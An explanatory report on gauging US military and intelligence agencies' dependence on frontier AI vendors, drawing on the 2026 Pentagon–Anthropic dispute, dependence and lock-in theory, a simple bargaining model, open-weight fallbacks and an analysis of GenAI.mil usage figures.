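# How to tell when security agencies have become dependent on frontier AI vendors

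## Agencies, vendors and the terms at stake

Military and intelligence agencies in the United States now do much of their analysis, planning and office work with large language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They mostly buy these models from frontier vendors, the few companies with the most capable models, mainly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency depends on a vendor when giving up the vendor's models would seriously harm its work.

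Such dependence affects who controls how the models are used. An agency can easily accept a condition such as a limit on surveillance or a duty to keep logs while it is still trying a model out. Once staff rely on the model every day, the same condition may threaten work they no longer know how to do any other way. Outsiders got a rare look at the problem in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) quarreled with Anthropic over limits on the use of its model Claude and then set about removing Claude from its systems.

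### From the model to the user

Several layers of supply lie between a model and the soldier or analyst who reads its output. The vendor trains the model. A cloud provider runs it on servers the government has cleared for data of a given sensitivity. An integrator connects it to the agency's own data and to other software. The platform is the system a user logs in to, and the workflow is the series of steps by which a staff officer gets from a question to a briefing, or from a drone video to a strike order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security work, also counts chips and data-labeling systems, which sit below the model, as part of the AI "technology stack".

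The vendors at each layer vary from one system to the next. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs it for about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join, but users got it only on August 31, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan.

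On classified networks, an integrator sits between the agency and the model vendor. Palantir, a data-integration company, built the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to find targets and plan strikes. Maven draws on a language model through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer that the think tank CSIS wrote while Claude was still Maven's model. Claude reached Maven through a partnership that Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) notes that Claude ran on Amazon's cloud.

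In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok instead (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list for the Pentagon as a whole: xAI, OpenAI, Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run on their own machines. Sankar said that people who build applications choose among them (interview summarized in Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

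| Layer | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Maven (classified) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Google, OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI and xAI; earlier Anthropic |
| Cloud provider | Google Cloud for Gemini; a government cloud for ChatGPT | Amazon, for Claude |
| Integrator | No outside company in Palantir's role | Palantir |
| Platform | GenAI.mil | Maven Smart System |
| Workflow | Policy summaries, contract drafts, travel forms | Finding targets, comparing weapons, ordering strikes |

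Anyone who goes looking for these companies in public records should know that Grok's supplier appears variously as xAI, SpaceX and Starshield AI.

The intelligence agencies publish much less. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in February that national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis and cyber operations, among other things (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Parts of the intelligence community also use Maven. Most of the other evidence is indirect. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, an article on a contractors' trade site, reports that the CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, and that the office has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. Those dealings may not have involved purchases, and the list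 doesn't show which layer each company would supply. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is setting up an AI center that should be fully operational in January 2027. The NSA wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, but its deputy director would not name the companies in the government's voluntary testing program.

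### Adoption and dependence

GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026), and about half a million people count as "power users" (Harper, 2026). Both figures measure adoption, meaning how many people use a tool and how often, but not what would happen if the tool became unavailable.

Suppose every clerk in a headquarters uses a chatbot to shorten memos and fill in forms. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists similar tasks, including summarizing policy documents, drafting procurement papers and making compliance checklists. If the chatbot vanished, the clerks would switch to another one on the menu or write the memos themselves. GenAI.mil itself seems fairly loosely integrated into people's work. One official complained to Vincent that it could not access an email inbox and that other software could not call it. The official also said that 20 minutes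 at home with a private Claude subscription covered what took four hours on government systems. These weaknesses are a reason to think that many of its users could do without it.

CSIS cites an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Twenty users are too few to show up in any adoption figure, but without Maven their commander would have to find a couple of thousand people or accept far fewer strikes.

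The figure comes from a training exercise, not from war. Claude very probably contributed nothing to the saving, because Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024. The saving came from software that recognizes objects in images and puts many data sources on one map. Those 20 people depended heavily on Palantir's system and hardly at all on a frontier vendor.

### Dependence on whom?

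The Pentagon itself admits to one kind of dependence, reliance on a single vendor. Michael called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". Claude had no substitute on Maven's networks, meaning that no other model was both good enough and already approved for use there. In March 2026, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

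The remedy for dependence is a second supplier, and the White House memorandum gives agencies 120 days to rework their purchasing so that they can quickly take on models from several vendors. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head may grant an exception of up to a year where national security makes the relationship necessary. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers. These exceptions could become a good test of dependence, since each would be close to a written admission that the agency depends on the vendor, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

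Adding suppliers does not reduce an agency's dependence on the frontier vendors as a group. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, makes this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describing the government as a large customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". An agency with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on one menu can drop any of them within days, but switching does not help if all three companies refuse to let auditors in. Open-weight models reduce the dependence somewhat, because an agency that has the files can keep running them whatever their maker decides. The agency still has to judge, task by task, whether they are good enough.

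An agency can become more dependent on an integrator even as it becomes less dependent on each model vendor. When Palantir swaps one model for another behind AIP, the user's interface, workflow and data feeds can stay the same. US Central Command's version of Maven had 179 such feeds in 2024. Palantir also sells this ease of swapping, and Sankar credited it with the growth of the company's commercial business. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having a choice of models prevents lock-in to a single model vendor, but it doesn't reduce dependence on the integrator that provides the choice.

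### What the terms are

Terms are binding conditions on how an agency may use a model. The 2026 dispute centered on two terms that restricted use, and Amodei explained the reasoning for both.

The first limit would bar the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Amodei's example was data that the government can already buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. The other limit would bar the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human. Amodei objected mainly to their reliability. He accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to defense, and he did not object to partly autonomous ones.

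The Pentagon instead wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the military use a model for any legal purpose. In the surveillance example, the clause permits buying the records if doing so is legal, so the only remaining limits are the laws Congress has passed.

Other terms get less attention. Most of the ones below appear in Wei and Shu, a conceptual paper without experiments that is useful here mainly as a checklist.

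- Testing: somebody checks that the model does the job before staff rely on it, and checks again when the vendor changes it.
- Version control: the agency can "pin" one version of a model and roll back to it. An update may change what a model gets wrong, or what it refuses to do.
- Logging: the system records which model and version ran, what the user asked, which rules came into play and where a person stepped in.
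- Audit: someone can inspect those records afterwards. Without them an agency may be unable to work out why a model withheld an answer.
- Exit rights: the vendor keeps the service going during a handover, and the system has connections that another model can fit. Amodei offered the Pentagon a handover of this kind, with Claude available for as long as it was needed.

For the last item, Wei and Shu also propose testing whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

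Of these terms, a limit on surveillance protects the public from the agency, while version control and exit rights protect the agency from the vendor. Logs can do either, depending on who can read them. The White House memorandum is firmest on protecting the agency, requiring that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the forces depend on. It rules out only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Wei and Shu worry instead that a vendor's restrictions could determine what a state's armed forces can do. Much of this disagreement is about whether existing law already sets the right limits, since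 someone who thinks it does will see a vendor's extra limits as interference.

### Who can set them, and when

A vendor can set terms in its contract or usage policy, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Agencies can set terms through their own rules and purchasing requirements, and the president can direct them. The White House memorandum, for instance, ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Such rules can be made and undone quickly. The memorandum repealed its predecessor in a single sentence, and it states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

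Unlike either of them, Congress can bind an agency whichever vendor it uses and whoever is president. Amodei points to opposition from both parties on purchased data, but that opposition doesn't bind agencies unless Congress passes a statute. Courts interpret existing terms and laws only when somebody sues. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems. In September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Cases like these affect terms indirectly, because other vendors learn from them how much they stand to lose by insisting on a limit.

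Each of these actors has its own window for setting terms, the period in which it can still get them without giving up too much. Anthropic's window at the Pentagon closed on a Friday in late February. Within hours OpenAI had announced a deal to put ChatGPT into classified settings in Claude's place, and said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon needed a replacement, which gave OpenAI a chance to set terms, though evidently a rushed one. The company later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

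Each additional vendor on the network makes one company's refusal matter less, as models of bargaining would predict. An agency with three approved AI models can tell any of the vendors to accept pinned versions and full logs or lose the work, so it has more opportunity to set terms as the vendors have less.

The number of vendors matters less for Congress, since a statute can restrict a use of AI no matter who supplies the model. But a use is harder to restrict once an agency relies on it. A ban on feeding purchased location data to a model disrupts no operations if it passes before analysts start doing it. Two years after they start, officials can show Congress a list of operations that the ban would stop. A policy of using many vendors and adopting AI quickly could therefore free an agency from dependence on any single company and still leave Congress less able to restrict what the agency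 does with AI. A court may get involved even later, after the agency has built the disputed use into its work and someone with standing to sue has found out about it.

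## What theory says makes a buyer dependent

Social scientists studied dependence long before anyone sold language models. A sociologist defined it, several economists explained how a buyer who starts with many possible suppliers can end up tied to one, and a theorist of technology policy argued that whole societies face a similar problem.

### Four accounts of dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) defined actor A's dependence on actor B as rising with how much A wants something B can provide, and falling with how easily A can get it elsewhere. The difficulty of switching counts too, so an agency with three chatbots on offer still depends on the one it uses if moving to another would take a year. Emerson then defined B's power over A as equal to A's dependence on B. In this sense, a vendor is powerful only in relation to a particular buyer.

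Power is also only a potential, so outside observers may not see it until somebody makes an unwelcome demand. An agency may depend heavily on a vendor for years and leave no public trace, because the vendor never asked for anything the agency minded giving.

The weaker party can want less from the stronger one, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger one, or join forces with others in the same position. The Pentagon's move to several vendors is an example of finding other sources. Emerson also described a response that leaves the dependence unchanged, in which the weaker party comes to mind the stronger one's demands less. Wei and Shu see this risk in military AI, where operators and procurement teams may adapt their expectations to what the dominant model will and won't do. An agency that had adapted this way would have few complaints about its vendor, so a lack of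 complaints is poor evidence of independence.

Emerson drew mainly on small-group research and left open how the factors behind dependence combine. His theory identifies what to look for but provides no ready way to measure it.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, described how a buyer that starts with many possible suppliers can end up tied to one. Several firms first bid for a contract on equal terms. The winner and the buyer then invest in things that are worth much less outside their relationship, such as special equipment, training, or the shorthand their staffs develop. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". The supplier often becomes dependent too, because it has invested in serving a single customer.

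If neither the agency nor the vendor has made investments specific to their relationship, the vendor has no advantage at renewal. It may keep the contract for a long time, but only by continuing to match its rivals' offers, so ten years with the same vendor doesn't prove dependence. With language models, the investments to look for are probably prompts tuned to one model's quirks, connections to data feeds, and analysts who have learned where that model tends to go wrong.

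Williamson (2009) pointed out in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a buyer can limit the problem by having the product redesigned to be less specific to one supplier, at some loss of performance. Wei and Shu propose a version of this for the military, in which software would first convert every model's output to a common format so that no later step relies on one vendor's peculiarities.

Technology can also loosen such ties. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* discusses remote mining towns, where a worker who built a house put savings into something worth little to anyone but the mine's employees. Cars and mobile homes changed that. AI coding agents might similarly loosen an agency's ties to a vendor by making it cheaper to rebuild the links between a model and the agency's systems. Klotz (2026) is more cautious in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, noting that organizations that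 build their own software with these agents still rely on an outside company's AI, and that software vendors are using AI to tie their customers in more closely.

Williamson cites more than 800 empirical tests of this line of theory by 2006, with broadly favorable results. None of them concerned language models.

A buyer faces switching costs if it will purchase a product repeatedly and would find it costly to change sellers. Sellers compete hard for such buyers at the start because they expect to earn the money back later, a pattern that *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models the early discount makes up for the later markup, but buyers usually do worse in practice, partly because a contract often covers only the present while the buyer is committing itself to a series of purchases. The pattern is clearest where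 sellers negotiate with each customer separately, as frontier vendors do with the Pentagon. Conditions of use may well change as prices do, with a vendor accepting audits to win its first contract and resisting them at the second.

Other buyers' choices can also lock an agency in. If neighboring commands have all adopted Maven, a command that chooses a different system is at a disadvantage, even if it has no history with any vendor. Still, Farrell and Klemperer describe lock-in as "seldom absolute".

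Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, wrote about society's control over a technology, not a buyer's hold on a seller. He argued that early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, which denies that this is a true dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people and institutions adjust to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control. In an intelligence agency, those groups might be program offices, contractors and the analysts themselves. They would defend the use of AI whoever supplied it, so bringing in a second vendor would not weaken them.

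Collingridge recommended making reversible decisions instead of trying to predict better. Exit rights and the option to roll back to an earlier model version fit that advice.

### A bargaining model

A simple model combines these ideas. When an agency and a vendor argue over a condition, each side's weakness is what it would lose without a deal. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose an agency uses a model worth 100 a month to it. The best substitute costs the same and is worth 90 a month, but the agency gets only 40 a month while it migrates. Over the next 24 months, staying is worth 2,400. If migration takes six months, leaving is worth 6 × 40 + 18 × 90 = 1,860, so the agency loses 540 by leaving. If migration takes one month, leaving is worth 40 + 23 × 90 = 2,110, so it loses 290.

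In general, with T for the months ahead, M for the months of migration, and V, S and D for the monthly value of the present model, the substitute and the work done during migration:

Loss = T × (V − S) + M × (S − D)

In the example, the lasting gap in quality costs 240 and each month of migration costs another 50.

The agency would accept a demand rather than leave if the demand would harm it less than this loss. How much the vendor can get also depends on what the vendor would lose if the agency left. Suppose it would lose 200 in profit. If the two sides split the gain from staying together evenly, a common assumption in bargaining theory, the side with more to lose concedes half the difference between their losses. With a six-month migration, the agency would lose 540, so it would concede (540 − 200) ÷ 2 = 170. It might pay this in money or accept a limit on use that does 170 worth of damage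 to its work.

| Situation | Agency's loss from leaving | Who concedes, and how much |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month migration | 540 | Agency, 170 |
| Six months, substitute worth 95 | 450 | Agency, 125 |
| Six months, but work continues at 70 | 360 | Agency, 80 |
| One-month migration | 290 | Agency, 45 |
| One month, substitute worth 97 | 129 | Vendor, 35.5 |
| No substitute, work stays at 40 | 1,440 | Agency, 620 |

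Halving the quality gap saves the agency 90, while cutting migration from six months to one saves 250. With these numbers, an agency worried about dependence should work on migrating faster before it looks for a slightly better second model.

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula. If twice as many people use the model in the same way, the loss and the value of staying both double, so the loss remains 22.5% of the total. More users make an agency more dependent only if they make migration slower or the interruption worse, for instance because more people need retraining.

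The outcome depends as much on the vendor's potential loss of 200 as on the agency's potential loss of 540. A government can raise the vendor's loss by threatening its other business, as the Pentagon did with the supply-chain-risk designation. If the vendor stood to lose 1,000, it would concede 230 to the agency, even though the agency would be just as dependent as before.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that both sides know the numbers and that everything has a price. But a vendor may refuse to allow a use however much it is offered, and officials may accept a large loss to discourage other vendors from setting limits. The model is better at showing which side has the stronger bargaining position than at predicting what either side will do.

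The model also measures the obstacle Congress faces in forbidding the use. If staff can manage 40 a month without AI, the agency loses 1,440 under a ban, however many substitutes it has. The loss grows if staff forget how to work without AI.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Adding more closed models does not reduce that 1,440 if all the vendors refuse the same thing, or if someone cuts off access to all of them. Open-weight models can help because the agency holds its own copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a model.

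An agency in a US-allied country that relies on an American model depends on the US government as well as the vendor, because either can cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

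The better a fallback is, the more it protects the buyer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the leading open-weight models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, matching a score Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. A US military agency is unlikely to put a Chinese model on a secret network, so the American model's lag of about six months is probably the better figure for the Pentagon.

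These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates differ somewhat. The research group Epoch AI puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose data outsiders can't see. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests. If so, the longer lag is closer to what an agency would notice in its own work.

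For much office work, a lag of a few months may hardly matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks of under eight hours. The lag matters more for hacking. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never got the engine to run code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller gap. But an agency that breaks into networks could lose some abilities altogether by falling back on an open model.

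Suppose the agency in the example has an open-weight model worth 80 and can switch to it in a month. If every closed vendor withdrew, the agency would lose 520 instead of 1,440. In a dispute with one vendor, the open-weight model makes no difference as long as the agency can adopt the closed substitute worth 90 just as quickly, since it would choose that instead. A one-month switch is realistic only if the agency already has the model files, the hardware and the security approval.

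An agency can keep using an open model it already has indefinitely, but it depends on developers to release new ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term outlook for open models as more a question of economics than of ability. New releases also face political risk. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

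A vendor that releases open weights also loses most of its power to set terms, because it has few practical ways to enforce limits on a model that runs on someone else's machines.

### Three rival predictions

The theories disagree about when someone can still win terms.

One prediction, in the spirit of Collingridge, is that a tool becomes harder to restrict as it is adopted. Restrictions on its use would come early or hardly at all, and later proposals would get weaker as more offices relied on it. A strict new limit on a use that was already widespread would be evidence against this prediction.

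Emerson and Williamson give reason to expect that as an agency comes to rely on one model, its vendor will be better able to keep its limits on use or charge more. If a vendor had to give up its terms while the agency had no substitute, that would be evidence against this prediction, unless the government had found a way to make the vendor's losses from a split even larger than the agency's.

The more optimistic prediction is that each new model generation and each contract renewal gives the agency a new chance to negotiate. Vendors release new models every few months, and an agency that has to retest and retrain for its own vendor's upgrade is already doing part of the work of switching. In the example, if the upgrade also means a month at 40, moving to the rival costs only 230 more than staying, down from 290. New terms should then cluster around renewals and major releases. But an established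 supplier benefits at renewal from everything the two sides have built together, so the agency also needs a rival that could really take over.

All three could be right, each about a different actor. The terms that each side has actually won and lost are the test.

### What to ask of a public signal

A good signal of dependence would reveal the quantities in the formula: the number of approved substitutes, the quality of the best one, the time it takes to migrate, and the performance lost during migration. The number of substitutes matters because an agency with only one may leave its vendor only to become dependent on the next. Agencies rarely publish migration times or performance losses, though Claude's removal offers a real case of migration.

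Most public evidence covers only part of this, so it helps to check what a signal measures. The user counts for GenAI.mil, for example, measure none of these quantities.

It also matters who published the figure and why. Officials who run a platform like to show that people use it, and a vendor in a lawsuit may have reason to describe itself as hard to replace. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. One example is the CDAO head's admission, during the dispute with Anthropic, that leaving the company would not be quick.

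The last check is whether the signal appears early enough to influence the contract's terms. A court filing may prove beyond doubt that an agency couldn't do without a model, but if it comes out a year after the contract was renewed, it is of little use to anyone who wanted to attach a condition. A rougher sign before the renewal may be more useful.

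## User counts on GenAI.mil

The user counts for GenAI.mil are the most widely quoted numbers on AI in the US military. The Pentagon has released them piecemeal, in speeches, press releases and answers to reporters. An official gave the first total in February 2026, answering questions for DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. The April figure, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, comes from a conference talk by Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary for science and technology. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) repeated numbers from a Pentagon LinkedIn post.

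Three totals date from June. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes Emil Michael for one, a CDAO press release (2026) gives another, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) attributes the third to the CDAO's head. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quoted Michael's deputy, James Mazol, and Graham reported a weekly count from Stanley.

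| Date | Wording | Whose words | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "just 80,000 AI users in December" | DefenseScoop, paraphrasing Michael in June 2026 | Unclear |
| February 2, 2026 | "1.1 million unique users" | Pentagon official, in DefenseScoop | Everyone so far |
| April 23 | "more than 1.2 million discrete users" | DefenseScoop, paraphrasing Glassman | Everyone so far |
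| May 22 | "1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts processed" | CDO Magazine, paraphrasing the LinkedIn post | Probably everyone so far |
| June 12 | "one-and-a-half-million people", out of a workforce of 3.5 million, "using AI every day" | Michael, in DefenseScoop | Daily users, if taken literally |
| June 23 | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO | Everyone so far |
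| June 30 | "has reached 1.7 million users" | Edwards, paraphrasing Stanley | Probably everyone so far |
| September 22 | "1.7 million of our 3 million [personnel] have used GenAI.mil" | Mazol, in Harper | Everyone so far |
| September 22 | "about half a million power users" | Mazol, in Harper | People who use it nearly every day |
| September 24 | "more than 2 million users in one week" | Graham, reporting Stanley | One week's users |

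The September figures appear to be the latest. Any newer ones may be listed under either CDAO or Super Intelligence Office, the name the CDAO took in November, according to an announcement reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026).

### What the totals count

Most of these totals seem to be cumulative, meaning they include everyone who has ever used the platform, even someone who tried it only once in December. A cumulative total cannot fall, and it would have kept rising through the spring as new people joined, even if half the early users had stopped using the platform.

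Michael's June figure of 1.5 million daily users is hard to reconcile with the other counts. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated it, but DefenseScoop quoted the same sentence and wrote only that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform. DefenseScoop's reading is almost certainly right. Eleven days after the speech, the CDAO put the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil at a little over 1.6 million, so 1.5 million daily users would mean that more than nine in ten of them used it every day. In September, Mazol counted only about half a million people who used generative AI "pretty much every day".

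The two September figures also conflict. Within days of each other, officials reported 2 million weekly users and 1.7 million users overall, but the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform. Mazol's figure of 1.7 million was probably out of date. Stanley had given it twelve weeks earlier, when Kelley (2026) reported it as "almost" 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The total had grown by half a million in the ten weeks before that, so it would be strange if growth had then suddenly stopped, especially as ChatGPT and Grok had since joined the platform. But the weekly figure could also be inflated, for instance if it counts a person once for each model they open. If it is accurate, it is more informative than any of the cumulative totals because it excludes people who have stopped using the platform.

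The starting point of 80,000 is even less reliable. Michael gave it for December 2025, while Mazol gave it for the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier. Neither date fits well with usage of NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory ran for unclassified work. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that more than 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it before it closed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that over 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force had tried it within three months of its launch in June 2024. The baseline may be an old figure for that one tool, though no official has explained its source. Growth to 1.7 million users is a 21-fold increase from 80,000, but less than a two-and-a-half-fold increase from 700,000.

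Officials don't agree on the size of the workforce either. Mazol used 3 million and Michael 3.5 million, so 1.7 million users could be 57% or 49% of the department. Neither explained whom he counted. Glassman doubted that the share would ever reach 100%, since the department employs many mechanics and others who don't work at a computer.

### Prompts per person

The May figures of 57 million prompts and 1.3 million users give a rough average of 44 prompts per user. GenAI.mil had then been open for a little over 23 weeks, so each user entered just under two prompts a week. But some people joined late. If new users arrived evenly between the published totals, the average user had been on the platform for about 18 weeks and entered about two and a half prompts a week. Someone revising a single memo with a chatbot could easily enter that many in ten minutes.

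An average like this could come from very different patterns of use. There were about 115 working days between the launch and May 22, so staff entered roughly half a million prompts per working day. If serious users enter ten a day, about 50,000 people could have entered almost all of these, while the other 1.25 million entered next to nothing. Alternatively, everyone could have entered one or two prompts a week. Those 50,000 people might struggle without the platform, but hardly anyone would if use were spread evenly.

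If the claimed half a million power users had each entered just one prompt per working day, they would account for all the prompts entered up to May. Either there were far fewer power users then than in September, or the standard for a "power user" is low. Even at one prompt each, the claimed 1.5 million daily users in June would have entered three times the average daily volume.

The history page on the CDAO's website has a second data point, "1 million unique active users with nearly 40 million prompts", dated only 2026. If those figures are from early February, when officials first announced passing a million users, staff entered prompts about four times as fast in the first two months as in the next three and a half. One might expect such a steep drop if people tried the tool because their boss told them to. But "active" may mean a narrower group that reached a million only in the spring,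 in which case the rate may not have dropped.

By April, users had also built more than 100,000 agents, meaning versions of the model customized for particular tasks, such as drafting after-action reports. Glassman said that building them had taken two weeks, while The Next Web reported under five weeks. The CDAO's June press release refers to "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but a week later Stanley still gave the figure as more than 100,000. By late May, people had opened about 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine per agent if there were 100,000 agents. Many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped.

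The remaining agents may still matter more for dependence than the logins. Staff built them with Google's Agent Designer and would probably have to rebuild them to move to ChatGPT or Grok. They are a small example of the investments in one supplier that Williamson described. A count of the agents that people still use every week, with each agent's tasks, would be a fairly good signal of dependence on Google.

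### What people use it for

Nearly all the reported uses are office work. Soon after the launch, troops said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* that they were using the platform for award packages, emails, memos, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, and said the model covered points he hadn't thought of. A reservist had drafted 60-day training plans. In June, Michael said that the platform's users were average employees and not the "warfighters in Central Command".

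He also made the best-known claim about time saved. Speaking as a hypothetical employee who owes Congress an annual report, he described loading all the papers into the model and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He didn't name a report or cite a measurement. Glassman gave a more specific example in April. He said a team that had lost people had a report due to Congress, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later, they told him it was their best report in five years. He didn't identify the report, and the judgment of its quality came from the team that wrote it.

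Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, puts the number of such reports at more than 1,400 a year. If Michael's figure is right and applies to all of them, saving 195 hours on each would free about 273,000 hours a year, equal to roughly 130 full-time jobs in a department of 3 million people. The true saving is probably smaller, since many of the reports must take far less than 200 hours without AI, and someone has to check the drafts. The Next Web notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates or other measures of the platform's output quality. Glassman doubted that there would ever be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when word processors replaced typewriters.

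An agency that saves time with AI becomes dependent on it when the people who could do the work without it leave. If the staff who used to spend 200 hours on a report are still there, they can go back to the old method. Glassman came close to describing this when he spoke of the department's deferred resignation program, which had encouraged staff to quit. The department had lost "some really, really good people", he said, and pressure on staffing would continue, but it now had GenAI.mil. An office that has cut its writers because a model drafts its reports would have trouble during an outage, however few prompts it enters. Staffing plans that rely on AI would therefore be better evidence of dependence than the five-hour report.

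The complaints suggest the opposite. The official who told Vincent about the missing links to email spoke nine months after launch, but users had found gaps from the start. In December 2025 a defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" at getting less capability than NIPRGPT had offered. The same official objected that Google's tool drew on stored web content by default, a setting users could turn off only if they knew where to look. The reservist found that his training plans lacked the military's doctrinal terms. But a senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the service had received, if not the best.

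Lack of training was another common complaint. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses and there was a waiting list, but those 50,000 were only about 3% of the users Michael claimed. Many of the rest have presumably taught themselves or use the platform for simple tasks.

### Orders to use it and the closing of older tools

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using GenAI.mil on the day it opened. His email said that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (quoted in Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). A message on office computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and some staff suspected hackers. Within two months, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, and the Navy described it as "mandated". Glassman said in April that the department was encouraging staff to use it and that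 they were "pressurized to use it". The CDAO also has a task force to speed adoption, which has been streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

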